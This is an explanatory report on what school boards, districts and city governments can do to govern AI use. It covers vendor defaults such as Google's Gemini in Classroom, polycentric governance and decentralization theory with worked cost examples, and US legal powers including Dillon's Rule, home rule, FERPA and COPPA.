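# What local institutions can and cannot do in governing AI use

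## What are local institutions, and how does AI reach them?

Local institutions are public bodies below the state or national level that make decisions for one place. The most familiar are school boards, school districts and municipalities. They now have to decide questions about artificial intelligence, such as whether a seventh grader may ask a chatbot for help with an essay or whether a city clerk may use one to answer a resident's complaint. Most of these questions concern generative AI, software that produces text or images in response to a prompt. Local bodies buy nearly all of this software, or get it free, from companies that sell the same product to thousands of other customers. State and national governments can take back the powers these bodies act under.

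The United States had 91,438 local governments in 2025, including 19,489 municipalities and 12,535 independent school districts, according to the US Census Bureau's *Government Organization Summary Report* (Silva and Wintemute, 2026). Another 1,318 school systems are "dependent", meaning they are agencies of a state, county, city or town rather than separate governments. Maryland, Virginia and North Carolina have only dependent systems. So in some places an independent school government makes the decisions about AI in classrooms, and in others a branch of the county or city does.

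### Who decides what

A school district runs the public schools of an area, usually under an elected or appointed school board. Most boards approve the annual budget, set district policies, hire and evaluate the superintendent, and approve union agreements, according to PACE, a research center on California education policy. Members need no background in education. The superintendent is the district's chief executive and, as Delano Public Schools' *Role of the Superintendent* explains, the only employee the board hires directly. The board's job is to make sure the schools are well run, not to run them itself, according to the Michigan Association of School Boards' *Roles and Responsibilities*.

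Decisions about AI don't divide neatly along that line. Whether young children may use a chatbot at all is clearly a policy question for the board. Choosing the chatbot, accounts and settings looks like administration, yet the settings determine much of what students see. Policy and administration can also move at different speeds, as in Miami-Dade County, Florida. In August 2025 its board directed the superintendent to develop AI guidance, including a tiered framework that teachers could apply to assignments. A year later Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *In the US, Caution Rules on AI Ahead of K-12 School Year*, could find no published rules, though by then the district had arranged with Google to offer its chatbot, Gemini, to high school students and teachers.

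The city council is a municipality's elected legislature and passes local laws and the budget. Its role in buying software varies. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) found in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* that some cities put every contract before the council and others do not. The city technology office checks new software for security and for compatibility with existing systems. Some cities require this check before any department can buy software, while in others the office only gives advice, and a department such as the police can buy software without consulting it.

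Other countries divide responsibilities differently. In the United Kingdom, the national government sets much of the policy while local councils deliver most public services. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 policymakers, practitioners and charity-sector professionals about AI under this arrangement, and heard that national principles give councils too little concrete guidance. In Denmark, municipalities run the public schools, so the same elected council is responsible for schools and city services.

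### Four routes in

Most people picture AI reaching an institution through a deliberate purchase. Charleston County, a South Carolina district with nearly 50,000 students, spent two years developing an AI policy and then used it to decide which tools to allow. This school year its teachers have MagicSchool, which helps them plan lessons and classroom activities, and students may get it later. But officials can also approve a purchase without noticing that it includes AI. In 2023 the San Diego school board voted unanimously, without discussion, for a contract with the publisher Houghton Mifflin that was listed on the agenda with more than 70 other items. The contract included a tool that suggests grades for students' writing. The Markup's *California's Two Biggest School Districts Botched AI deals* (2024) cited local reporting that nobody on the board seemed to know about the tool.

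AI also arrives without a new contract, as a feature added to software already in use, such as Google Classroom, which teachers use to hand out and collect work. On August 4, 2026, Google (2026) gave notice that the Gemini tab in Classroom, until then open only to adult students, would be available to students of all ages from August 10. Students can use it to turn a teacher's materials into flashcards or a practice quiz. The control for the tab is on by default, but students get the tab only if an administrator has also switched on the Gemini app or Gemini Notebook, a companion study tool, and the district had not already turned the tab off for students. Google had announced the plan in June and considers that fair warning. Michael Martin, principal of Plymouth High School in Ohio, said in *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* (Jiang, 2026)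 that he learned of the change from a news story.

Much embedded AI is less conspicuous than Gemini, which has its own name and tab. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) lists layout helpers in Canva and PowerPoint, translation programs for students learning English, and applications that read text aloud.

Employees sometimes bring free AI tools into local government themselves. In one city that Johnson and colleagues studied, a worker had begun using a free AI transcription service that had no proper way of getting people's consent to data collection and could have passed residents' information to the company. Purchasing rules often miss free tools because employees in many cities can make purchases below a certain dollar amount at their own discretion. British councils have the same problem. Participants told Lyu and colleagues that staff "secretly" paste sensitive case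 notes into ChatGPT, and one said that council traffic to the chatbot had increased by well over a thousand users a month.

AI also reaches local institutions through people's own phones and accounts. Plymouth High School keeps Gemini off because its teachers, as a group, have had no training in it, but nearly all its students can reach the chatbot on their smartphones. Seven in ten American teenagers use AI for schoolwork, according to a Common Sense Media survey that Mills Rodrigo cites, and fewer than a third have discussed in class what AI is and how it works. This personal use is harder to govern than staff adoption of free tools. A city can set conditions on how its clerks do their jobs because it employs them, but a school has little control over what students do at home.

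### How far a local decision can reach

A local body's bluntest option is to accept or refuse a product. Chicago's school district keeps a list of approved software, and in December 2025 it began blocking unapproved outside AI products on its network, Education Week (2026) reported. One city in the study by Johnson and colleagues stopped paying for the video-meeting service Zoom because staff were uneasy about its AI notetaker. Refusal works best on standalone products. It is much harder to refuse one function inside a program that the whole institution depends on, and Victor Lee, a Stanford education professor, told Klein that it may be impossible to simply switch off generative AI for entire schools.

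Configuring a product means keeping it and changing its settings. With Gemini in Classroom, an administrator can put all users under 18 into an organizational unit, which is a group of accounts with common settings, and turn the feature off for that unit. But the vendor decides which settings administrators can change. Common Sense Media's *What to Know About Google Turning On Gemini for Schools* complained that neither parents nor administrators nor students could turn off the AI built into Google Search. Los Angeles school officials, who had announced a moratorium on student use of generative AI, resorted to telling students not to interact with the AI summaries above their search results, which is hard to do once a student has read one.

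Local institutions have the widest effect when they get a seller to change its product, but such changes are the hardest to credit to any one district or city. In November 2026, after a backlash against AI in schools, Google said that Guided Learning would become the default chatbot in Google Classroom. *Facing a backlash to AI in schools, Google promises changes* (Meltzer, 2026) describes it as a mode designed to walk students through lessons instead of doing the work for them. Google also made access to Google Search conditional on accepting its AI features, a requirement that district leaders are still contesting. Two months before the announcement, Kelly Clancy, a New York parent who campaigns for caution, had argued that restrictions push companies to remove the worst features. The sequence fits her argument, but parents, advocacy groups and researchers were pressing Google at the same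 time as the districts, so the effect of the districts' decisions is difficult to isolate.

Local officials acting alone tend to report less success. Some city employees Johnson and colleagues interviewed had dealt with vendors that would not let them opt out of new AI features. A participant in the British interviews described councils as "at the mercy of vendors to an extent", able to send feedback but not assured of a timely response.

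### A test of influence

A local decision shapes AI use if it leads to a different outcome than the vendor default would have, and if that difference lasts in practice. The vendor default is the setting a product has when the customer changes nothing. Votes, guidebooks and press releases are easy to count, but they are weak evidence that anything changed.

The comparison has to be made product by product, because companies start from very different places. These were the terms for schools as Jiang reported them in September 2026:

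| Product | What students get before the district acts |
|---|---|
| Gemini in Google Classroom | On for all ages, where the district had already given students the Gemini app or Gemini Notebook |
| Microsoft Copilot | Off; an administrator can turn it on for students aged 13 and over |
| OpenAI's free workspace for teachers | No student access; the teen version of ChatGPT runs on personal accounts |
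| Anthropic's Claude | No access for minors; the classroom product is for teachers only |

A district that keeps the default settings gives children a chatbot if it uses Google's products but not if it uses Microsoft's. A rule of "no chatbots before high school" would override Google's default but match Microsoft's.

Plymouth High School shows why the test has a second half. Its decision to keep Gemini off makes a difference inside Google Classroom, where the tab could otherwise have appeared, for as long as the setting stays in place. The decision probably has much less effect on whether Plymouth's teenagers use AI for their homework, since they have the same chatbot on their phones. Whether a local rule is effective therefore depends on which outcome is being judged. Miami-Dade's 2025 vote is a simpler case, because there are no published rules yet to compare with the default.

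The test misses some real decisions, such as when a board studies Gemini carefully, likes it and leaves it on. The baseline can also change. McNeal (2026) reported in *Google is making it harder for schools to say no to AI* that Google plans to switch off its AI tools for K-12 students next year unless administrators turn them on. A district that keeps the tools off departs from the default this year but will be following it next year, although nothing in its classrooms will have changed. If complaints from districts helped to change the default, the test will not detect their influence.

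### Decision-makers or rubber stamps?

How much influence local bodies have is disputed. One view treats them as real decision-makers, close to the people affected. Verhulst and Chwalisz (2025) call this approach "AI localism" in *The Case for Local and Regional Public Engagement in Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that the effects of AI in a hospital or a school differ from region to region, so the people who live with them know things that distant rule-makers miss. They also argue that residents are more likely to trust a decision they can watch and influence. Global bodies, by contrast, issue broad principles that they cannot enforce. *The urban right to AI* (2026) makes a more practical case for cities, which are not sovereign but commission infrastructure, buy services, regulate what happens in public facilities and manage the data from public administration.

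Verhulst and Chwalisz point to a database of 153 local initiatives, which is good evidence that local bodies are active. It does not show how many of the initiatives changed what an AI system did or who used it, the point sceptics dispute.

Sceptics argue that local bodies mostly ratify choices companies have already made. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Jiang that the Gemini rollout "defaults to adoption rather than permission". Justin Reich, who studies education technology at MIT, objected that schools must now manage technological change "whenever the tech industry decides we have to deal with it". Public bodies' reliance on outside suppliers gives this view some support. *Algorithmic Governance in the United States* (2026) found that none of the US cities it examined develops complex AI systems entirely in-house, and that most buy off the shelf. In Britain, Lyu and colleagues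 note, Microsoft has won more than £1 billion in contracts since 2018, nearly three times as much as the next supplier. But this reliance does not rule out local control, since cities also decide where their buses run without building them.

Both sides could accept nearly all of these facts. They disagree about whether a board or council that wants something other than what the company ships can get it, at what price, and for how long. The public record is often too thin to tell. On January 22, 2026, a technology officer in the San Francisco school district signed an agreement with OpenAI for up to 12,000 users of ChatGPT Edu, the company's product for schools and universities, at no cost to the district. The agreement's start date was February 2, but the board was not due to vote on it until February 10. It was on the consent agenda, the list of items that a board normally passes together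 without debate. Lee Tien of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called this "rubber-stamping" in an interview for San Francisco Public Press' *School District Approves OpenAI Contract Bypassing Board and Raising Student Privacy Concerns*. The district then took the item off the agenda. It did not say whether staff were already using the accounts, which would have made the board's approval a formality, or whether it had dropped the deal, possibly because of the prospect of a public vote.

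## What does polycentric governance theory predict about local control?

Economists and political scientists were debating what local governments should decide for themselves long before schools had chatbots, and two theories from that debate bear on AI. Polycentric governance theory explains how independent public bodies can serve an area well without merging into one, and the decentralization theorem sets out when local choice beats a uniform central rule. Both predict that local control works under certain conditions, and a school board that wants something different from what a software company ships meets only some of them.

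### Many governments or one

In the 1950s reformers complained that American metropolitan areas had too many governments. Cities, counties and special districts overlapped, each looking after its own affairs, and the reformers called the result organized chaos. They wanted a single government for each region, an idea nicknamed Gargantua.

In *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas*, Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) doubted that metropolitan areas had too many governments and that merging them would help. They proposed treating a metropolitan area as a polycentric political system, meaning one with many formally independent centers of decision-making. These centers form a system only if they take account of each other, by competing, signing contracts, cooperating, or taking their disputes to a court or other central authority. Whether they do so in a given place has to be observed.

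The article argued for matching the size of a government to the service it provides, which is different from arguing for small government. A playground mostly affects the people who live near it, so a neighborhood or town can manage it. Pasadena, California, could not control its severe smog because the air that carried it extended far beyond the city limits, so responsibility moved to the county and then increasingly to the state. The smog was a spillover, an effect that reaches people outside the jurisdiction where the decision was made. A government can also be too large for its task. In a city of three million, a great many people who will never use a local playground have a say over it, and residents of a very large jurisdiction might wait two or three years for a sidewalk.

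Vincent Ostrom and colleagues suggested several tests for choosing the scale of a governing body: whether its boundaries contain the problem, whether it is large enough to work efficiently, whether the people affected have a voice, and whether residents want to govern themselves at that level. For classroom AI, these tests support local control of some decisions but not others. A rule on whether seventh graders may use a chatbot for essays mainly affects the district's own students. Checking how that chatbot handles student data is much the same job in every district, so it costs less per district when a larger body does it.

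### Deciding is separate from doing

Much of the theory rests on a distinction between provision, which is deciding what service a community gets and on what terms, and production, which is doing the work. One body can provide a service that another produces. After Lakewood incorporated in 1954, Los Angeles County expanded its system of selling services to the cities within it. It sold policing at a set price per unit of one patrol car on continuous duty, with its support. A city could buy from the county, hire a private firm, contract with a neighboring city or do the job itself. The city's chief administrator became something like a corporate buyer bargaining for residents, and the county changed how it ran its police, fire and library services in response.

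A district that licenses Gemini formally resembles Lakewood, since the district provides the service and Google produces it. On this theory, a district can govern AI well without engineers, but it must be able to judge the service it gets. This was hard even with police patrols. Vincent Ostrom and colleagues pointed out that a count of arrests means little unless one knows local conditions. A tutoring chatbot is probably harder to judge, because the district can count log-ins much more easily than it can tell whether students are learning. They also warned that contracting out can weaken local control, because the workers answer to the vendor and officials may hear less about what is going on.

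### When local choice pays

The economist Wallace Oates formalized the case for local choice in 1972. His decentralization theorem concerns a service that benefits only the people of one area and costs the same to supply whether a local or a central government does it. If each area chooses the level that suits its residents, the result is at least as efficient as any single level a central government might impose on all of them. *A Decentralization Theorem of Taxation* (Lipatov and Weichenrieder, 2016) summarizes these conditions as no spillovers and no economies of scale, which are savings from doing something in larger quantities.

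The gain from local control comes from differences in what people want. Wallis and Oates, in *Decentralization in the Public Sector*, describe it as tailoring services to smaller and more homogeneous groups. If every district wanted the same restrictions on AI, local choice would only waste effort. *Optimal fiscal federalism* presents Oates's approach as a trade-off between the inefficiency of uniform central provision and the inefficiency of spillovers under local provision. However, *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"* (2007) found that greater spillovers can favor decentralization where local governments would spend more on a service than a central one, because residents then enjoy more of what their neighbors pay for.

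The theorem's most questionable premise is that a central authority must treat everyone alike. A software company can give each district its own settings from one central product, and a company that gives the same settings to every district has usually chosen to do so.

Polycentric theory also sets conditions for the governments themselves. Vincent Ostrom's *Polycentricity* (1972) lists three: units of government should match the scale of the effects they deal with, be able to cooperate where this benefits them all, and have some way to settle conflicts with each other. Ostrom also admitted that the 1961 article had neglected the general rules within which independent bodies operate, including how they are enforced. Southern California's water agencies, which pumped from the same underground basins, relied on state courts for enforcement. A school district in a dispute with a software company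 has its contract and whatever law applies, and both may be weak.

Polycentric governance also requires local bodies to have real authority. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) describes an economic planning model whose regional units send information to the center but make no decisions, hold no budgets and cannot appeal, and concludes that the model is not polycentric in Ostrom's sense. By the same standard, a district would qualify if it could refuse a vendor's product and spend the money elsewhere, but not if it could only send the vendor feedback.

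Finally, competition among local governments improves services only if residents and officials can see how neighboring places are doing. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, Vincent's wife and collaborator, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, put learning at the center of the theory. In *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change* (2010), she argued that independent units can use local knowledge, try different policies and copy what works. This depends on someone measuring the results. If a district never checks whether its AI rules reach the classroom, its neighbors can't tell whether the rules are worth copying.

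### A worked example

To see how these conditions interact, suppose three districts are choosing how tightly to restrict a chatbot, on a scale from 0 (open to everyone) to 10 (blocked). They want levels 2, 5 and 8. Each district's loss is the square of the distance between the level it gets and the level it wants, so a large mismatch is much worse than a small one.

A uniform rule at 5 gives losses of 9, 0 and 9, or 18 in total. No other uniform rule does better, because 5 is the average of what the districts want. If the vendor ships the product at level 9, with nearly everything switched off, and nobody can change it, the losses are 49, 16 and 1, or 66 in total. A default of 1, with nearly everything switched on, would also give a total loss of 66, but the district that wants tight restrictions would then have the largest loss.

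Changing the level takes work because someone has to vet the product by checking its privacy terms, security and suitability for children. Let c be the cost of vetting it once, in the same units as the losses.

| Arrangement | Total cost | If c = 5 | If c = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed vendor default at 9 | 66 | 66 | 66 |
| One central vetting, uniform rule at 5 | c + 18 | 23 | 30 |
| Three separate vettings, each district chooses | 3c | 15 | 36 |
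| One shared vetting, each district chooses | c | 5 | 12 |

Separate vetting is better than the central rule when 3c is less than c + 18, or when c is below 9. This threshold is the sample variance of the three preferences, a standard measure of how spread out they are, and the same holds for any number of districts. If the districts wanted 4, 5 and 6, the threshold would fall to 1, and it would rarely make sense for each to vet the product separately. So a state has a good case for a single rule if its districts are similar and the products are complicated, and for separate vetting if its districts are sharply divided and the products are simple.

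The comparison assumes that all three districts vet. If a district could instead keep the default for free, the one that wants level 8 would lose only 1 by keeping it and would have little reason to pay for a review. The other two would vet, at a total cost of 2c + 1, and local control would then beat the central rule for any c below 17.

Shared vetting with local choice costs less than separate vetting or a central rule at any positive c, and less than the fixed default as long as c is below 66. It removes the duplicated work without forcing the districts to agree on a level. But the districts have to trust the same reviewer, and the product has to let each of them choose its own level, and the calculation includes neither requirement. If the product's setting is locked, all three districts stay at 9 even if the review is flawless.

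### The police studies

Most of the early evidence for the theory came from studies of policing. In the 1970s Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues compared large and small police departments that served similar neighborhoods within each of three metropolitan areas, Indianapolis, Chicago and St. Louis. Other researchers repeated the comparison in Grand Rapids and Nashville.

The Chicago study had the sharpest contrast. Elinor Ostrom and Whitaker's *Community Control and Governmental Responsiveness* compared Phoenix and East Chicago Heights, two poor Black villages outside the city that ran their own police, with three matched Black neighborhoods inside it, using a survey of about 500 residents. Chicago's force had more than 12,500 officers and gave recruits a 31-week cadet program. Phoenix had four full-time and fifteen part-time officers, who received little formal training. A lieutenant in one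 of the villages used his own car on duty to save money. Each village spent about $40,000 a year on policing, roughly 7% of what Chicago spent on each matched neighborhood, by the researchers' estimate.

On eight of fifteen measures of police service, villagers' answers were about the same as those of residents in the Chicago neighborhoods, and on the other seven they were more favorable. About 46% of villagers agreed that local police treated everyone equally under the law, compared with 18% in the neighborhoods. Crime victimization rates were nearly identical.

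The study covers only five neighborhoods in one metropolitan area, and Ostrom and Whitaker cautioned against generalizing from them to all Black neighborhoods. Some of its measures rest on few people, such as the 30 villagers and 44 Chicagoans who reported how fast the police arrived. The neighborhoods were also imperfectly matched, since 37% of the villagers surveyed lived in public housing and none of the Chicago residents did, though the researchers thought this put the villages at a disadvantage in the comparison. The 7% figure probably exaggerates the savings, because the villages relied on the county sheriff for investigations and laboratory work.

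Larger studies found the same pattern. In one study of 102 departments, serving populations from 10,000 to 8 million, smaller departments provided equal or better service for similar or lower spending. Elinor Ostrom later wrote that her group never found a large department that outperformed smaller ones in the same metropolitan area in direct services such as patrol. But police across a metropolitan area were more efficient when a few producers handled support services such as radio communications and crime laboratories.

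Product vetting looks more like police laboratory work, because it takes specialist skill and the answer hardly changes from one district to the next. Deciding what AI is for in a particular school looks more like patrol, because it helps to know the place. However, the police studies compared large and small producers of a service, and a district that buys a chatbot is not producing it. The studies are therefore good evidence that small public bodies can run a service well, but much weaker evidence that they can control a service that someone else runs.

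### Objections and replies

Critics have long doubted that small bodies have the capacity to govern. The two villages partly support this doubt. They regularly lost their best officers to better-paying towns nearby and were too small and poor to qualify for most federal police grants. The usual reply is that larger bodies should do the specialist work and provide money, while small bodies keep the decisions. This works only if the specialists are competent, since one bad reviewer serving fifty districts would mislead all of them. Elinor Ostrom cites a study of 93 carbon-reduction projects which found that the consultants certifying them often lacked the necessary knowledge and spent only a few hours on each.

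Spillovers are a harder problem. A town that pays to control pollution while its neighbors don't puts its own businesses at a disadvantage, so every town has an excuse to wait. Elinor Ostrom also describes leakage, when a restriction in one place pushes the activity somewhere else. If a school keeps a chatbot off school accounts, as Plymouth High School does with Gemini, students can still use it on their phones. Local rules also burden sellers, who may not find it worthwhile to build a product for a few places with unusual requirements. *The Federalist's Dilemma*, cited in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025), similarly argues that states are useful laboratories for AI laws, but that a patchwork of rules is far from ideal for an activity that crosses state lines.

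*The urban right to AI* proposes setting minimum protections nationally and letting local bodies decide whether to go further. This works better for rules about how a school uses a product than for rules about how a company builds it. A ban on chatbots in one district's elementary schools has very little effect on the next district, while a requirement to redesign the chatbot affects every customer.

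Small governments may also be easier for a narrow group to capture and use for its own purposes. Critics of neighborhood control feared demagogues and corruption. The Chicago survey suggests otherwise, at least in those villages. There, 37% of villagers believed their police did not take bribes, compared with 21% of residents in the city neighborhoods, and villagers were more likely to think that talking to a local official would get results. Elinor Ostrom acknowledged the danger of what she called local tyrants and saw larger units as a check on them. The survey evidence concerns residents and police, so it has little bearing on whether a large software company finds a small school board easier to persuade than a state agency.

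A harder objection to answer is that when several bodies share authority, people may not know whom to hold to account. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) gives the example of the European Union, where a single AI system can break several laws at once and each breach goes to a different authority, such as the AI Office, a data protection authority or a national court. Vincent Ostrom defended overlapping agencies by arguing that they often do different jobs, as the FBI and a local police force do. This answers the charge of waste, but it does not help a parent who wants to know whether the teacher, the district, the state or the company decided that a child should have a chatbot.

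### Applying the theory to AI

Several recent works extend these ideas to AI, mostly through argument. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues for spreading decision rights over AI among many bodies, drawing on the political scientist James Scott's view that central schemes fail when they suppress local people's practical knowledge. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) applies American federalism to global AI governance. It proposes that societies coordinate on a few matters that threaten everyone, above all catastrophic concentrations of power, and remain free to experiment with much of the rest.

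These works explain why distributed control might be desirable but offer little evidence on whether a school board or city council has changed how its residents use AI. They also tend to treat overlap as a strength because one body can catch what another misses, but bodies that rely on the same supplier's information and settings can all make the same mistake.

### One seller and thousands of buyers

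Lakewood could bargain because the county knew that a dissatisfied city might hire a private firm or a neighbor instead. Vincent Ostrom and colleagues expected vendors to become more responsive as the number of vendors grew. Ostrom later wrote that a polycentric system can work only as long as no single set of decision-makers dominates all the others. He was thinking of governments, but if a school district's email, documents and coursework all run on one software company's products, that company's choices can constrain the district much as a higher government's would, even though the company has no formal authority over it.

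When one supplier dominates, the theory predicts that a district will have considerable say over whether to use a product, for which students, and under what classroom rules, because these are decisions about provision. It predicts much less say over how the product behaves, because a supplier with thousands of customers has little to fear from one customer's complaint.

*The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) models this problem mathematically. In the model, people hand decisions to a self-interested "center" and share its fixed cost, κ, equally, so each of the m members, including the center, pays κ/m. If one member leaves, each remaining member's share rises by κ/(m(m − 1)), and this is all the center loses. With a fixed cost of 100, the center loses 16.7 per round when one member leaves a group of three, and 0.11 when one leaves a group of thirty. A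 larger group therefore makes membership more attractive but reduces the center's loss when any one member leaves.

Suppose the center can gain an amount d per round by exploiting a member who is locked in for L rounds. The member then notices and leaves with probability α, and after each round the game continues with probability δ. The fear of losing that one member keeps the center honest only while

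m(m − 1) ≤ ακδᴸ / [d(1 − δᴸ)].

When κ = 100, d = 1, α = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, the threat works in groups of up to 21 if members can leave after every round, but only up to 12 if they are locked in for three rounds. Longer lock-in always weakens the threat.

The comparison with software is loose. A company earns money from each customer and doesn't split a fixed bill with them, so its loss when one district leaves need not shrink in quite this way. The simulations by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues are even less like school boards, since the 30 participants in each were AI agents. Competing groups kept forming but did not settle. Members gathered around a few centers, some of which exploited them, and the members then left and regrouped.

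The model still helps explain why one district's threat to leave may achieve so little, and it allows for remedies such as outside audits, legal penalties, damage to the center's reputation and members leaving together. In the group of thirty, the center would lose 0.67 per round instead of 0.11 if four other members left with the one it had exploited.

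## What legal powers do local institutions have over AI?

A school district can bargain over a chatbot only if it has the legal power to refuse one, which in the United States depends mostly on state law. The US Constitution does not mention local governments. Each state creates its own local governments, decides what they may do, and can later change those powers. Congress can override both states and localities on matters within its constitutional powers, such as interstate commerce.

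### Borrowed powers

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hunter v. City of Pittsburgh* (1907) treats cities as subdivisions that a state creates and keeps "at all times wholly under its legislative control". The case arose from a 1906 Pennsylvania law that let neighboring cities merge if most of their voters, counted together, approved. Pittsburgh had 321,616 people at the 1900 census, and neighboring Allegheny had 129,896. Most Allegheny voters opposed a merger, but Pittsburgh's outnumbered them. Allegheny residents sued unsuccessfully, complaining that they had paid for their own streets, lighting and water supply and would now pay taxes toward Pittsburgh's debts.

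A state can merge its cities or repeal their charters without their consent, but it cannot use this power to violate individual rights. In *Gomillion v. Lightfoot* (1960), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that Alabama could not redraw Tuskegee's boundaries to remove nearly all of its Black voters.

States differ in how much they let localities do without state permission. The stricter approach, Dillon's Rule, comes from two 1868 decisions by John F. Dillon, an Iowa judge. According to the National League of Cities' *Cities 101 Delegation of Power*, the rule gives a city only the powers that state law expressly grants, those necessarily implied by the grants, and those indispensable to the city's declared purposes. If there is reasonable doubt about whether a city has a power, the city doesn't have it. In the late 1800s, legislatures met only for short sessions every two years, so a city might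 have to wait for permission to do something new.

Many states responded to Dillon's Rule in the early 1900s by adopting home rule, a general grant of authority to local governments. Under home rule, a local government has any power that state law does not prohibit or conflict with, according to the Mid-America Regional Council's *Resources on Local Government Authority* (2024). Suppose a city wants to require stores to post a sign if their cameras use face recognition. Under Dillon's Rule, the city attorney has to find a statute that allows the ordinance, while under home rule the attorney has to check that no statute forbids it.

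The two labels are only rough guides. North Carolina fits neither, and a home-rule city may have broad powers over its own structure but narrow ones over taxes. In most states, home rule also gives limited protection against a legislature that overrides a local law. The National League of Cities (2020) drafted a model article for state constitutions that includes a presumption against state pre-emption, but it takes effect only in states that adopt it.

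School districts usually get their powers from education statutes rather than from a city's home-rule charter. California's Education Code gives districts relatively broad power, letting them run any program that does not conflict with the law or with the purposes of school districts. Elsewhere, a board may need more specific authority. Few states would dispute that a board can choose classroom software, so the practical question is usually whether another law limits the choice.

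### What local bodies can control

Local institutions have their strongest authority over their own staff and students. A city can tell its clerks which AI tools they may use and for what, though it may have to negotiate with a union. A school can set rules for student work and punish students who break them. In 2024 the parents of a student at Hingham High School in Massachusetts sued after the school penalized him for using AI on a history project, arguing that the student handbook had no rule about AI. A federal court refused to order a better grade, finding that officials could reasonably conclude he had cheated. He had copied AI-generated text that included citations to books that do not exist.

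A public school's authority over its students weakens outside school. In *Mahanoy Area School District v. B.L.* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a Pennsylvania school had violated the First Amendment by suspending a student from the cheerleading squad over a profane post she made off campus. A school can still punish a student for handing in a chatbot's essay, even one generated at home. But it would have a much weaker legal case for forbidding students to use chatbots at home for purposes unrelated to school.

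Spending is the next most secure power local institutions have. A district can refuse to buy a product or set conditions on the purchase, and courts give public bodies some protection when they act as ordinary customers. In the *Boston Harbor* case of 1993, the Supreme Court let a Massachusetts water authority require its contractors to follow a union agreement, because the authority was managing its own construction project. But in *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Court had ruled against Wisconsin for refusing to buy from companies that had repeatedly broken federal labor law. It held that the state was using its purchases to punish them, which was the federal government's job.

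The same distinction probably applies to AI. A city that requires a chatbot it buys to delete residents' messages after 30 days is setting terms for its own service. If the city refused to buy from any company that kept other customers' messages for longer, it would look more like a regulator, and federal law could more easily displace its policy.

Public bodies also control the data they hold, such as benefits files, camera footage and student records. They can often refuse to share it or attach conditions, although public-records laws, court orders and state reporting duties may require disclosure. An AI vendor cannot use records it never receives, but once it has them, the public body depends on its contract and on some way of checking compliance.

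Local bodies have much less certain authority to regulate what private companies and residents do. Dillon's Rule may deny them this power, and even a home-rule city can act only within its borders and subject to state law. The best-known example of such local regulation is New York City's law on hiring algorithms. Local governments also decide where companies may build data centers, but this land-use power, too, comes largely from state enabling acts (Nolon, 2020).

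### Who answers for student data

Two federal laws set most of the rules for student data. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA) applies to schools that receive federal education money, and the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) applies to companies.

| | FERPA | COPPA |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Schools and districts that receive federal education funds | Commercial online services aimed at children, or that know they are collecting children's data |
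| Whose information | Students of any age | Children under 13 |
| Normal rule | Consent before a school discloses personal information from education records | Parental consent before a company collects personal information |
| Main sanction | Loss of federal funds | Civil penalties |

FERPA generally requires a school district to get parents' written consent before giving student records to a software company. Department of Education regulations let the district share the records without consent if it treats the company as a "school official." Under this exception, the company must do work that the district would otherwise give its own employees, and the district must keep direct control over how the company uses and maintains the records. The company may not use them for other purposes or pass them on without authority.

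Direct control is hard to establish with a chatbot. When a student types an essay into an account the district licenses, the vendor may hold both the essay and the conversation about it. These are probably education records if the vendor keeps them on the district's behalf. A negotiated contract can limit what the vendor does with them, but a district that has accepted standard terms the company can rewrite at any time may struggle to show that it has direct control.

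FERPA makes the district responsible for these arrangements, but enforcement is weak. Parents can complain to the Department of Education, but the Supreme Court held in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002) that they cannot sue under the law. The department's main penalty, cutting off federal funds, is so severe that it went unused for decades. The department can also bar a vendor that misuses a school's records from receiving more records from that school for at least five years, and a small district might find this penalty more useful than the threat to its own funding.

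COPPA places the main duty on the company. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law, has long advised that a school may consent in place of parents if the company uses a child's information only for the school's educational purposes. A district can therefore approve a reading tutor that stores a nine-year-old's answers, but it cannot consent on parents' behalf to the company using those answers for advertising, and probably not to training a general commercial model on them.

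A company cannot shift its own legal duties onto a school that uses its product. In 2023 the FTC accused Edmodo, a classroom platform, of using children's data for advertising and of wrongly leaving schools to obtain parents' consent without properly explaining what this involved. The order included a $6 million penalty, which the FTC suspended because Edmodo could not pay.

The FTC finished a major revision of the COPPA rule in January 2025, and companies had to comply with most of the new requirements by April 22, 2026. Companies now need separate parental consent before they disclose a child's information to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service, and the FTC has said that disclosure to train AI is not. The revised rule also bars companies from keeping children's information indefinitely and protects biometric identifiers, such as voiceprints.

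In 2024 the FTC proposed writing school consent into the COPPA rule, with conditions on contracts. It left this out of the final version to avoid conflict with the Department of Education's planned changes to FERPA's regulations. A district's power to consent under COPPA therefore still rests on FTC guidance, which is easier to withdraw than a rule.

COPPA and FERPA give districts little help with teenagers' own accounts. COPPA protects only children under 13, and FERPA does not cover information that a student gives a company directly through a personal account. State privacy laws add some protection for school software. New York, for example, forbids schools and their vendors from selling students' personal information. But at a school like Plymouth High School, where students can use Gemini on their phones, these laws give the principal no control over what Google collects from students'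 personal accounts.

### How a state can limit local choice

A state can require a local body to make a policy, forbid a choice it has made, or override local rules altogether. Ohio has taken the mildest of these approaches by requiring every school district to adopt an AI policy. Such a requirement can leave the content largely to the district, so its effect depends on whether the board would have acted anyway.

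New York went further with the Lockport City School District, near Buffalo. The district spent more than $1 million from a state fund for school technology on a camera system that compared the faces of people in its schools with a watchlist. It switched the system on in January 2020. That December the governor signed a law barring schools statewide from buying or using biometric identification technology until the state had studied it and the education commissioner had allowed it. In September 2023 the commissioner, Betty Rosa, banned face recognition in schools but let districts decide whether to use other biometric tools, such as fingerprint readers. She told them to consider privacy, civil rights, effectiveness and parents' views.

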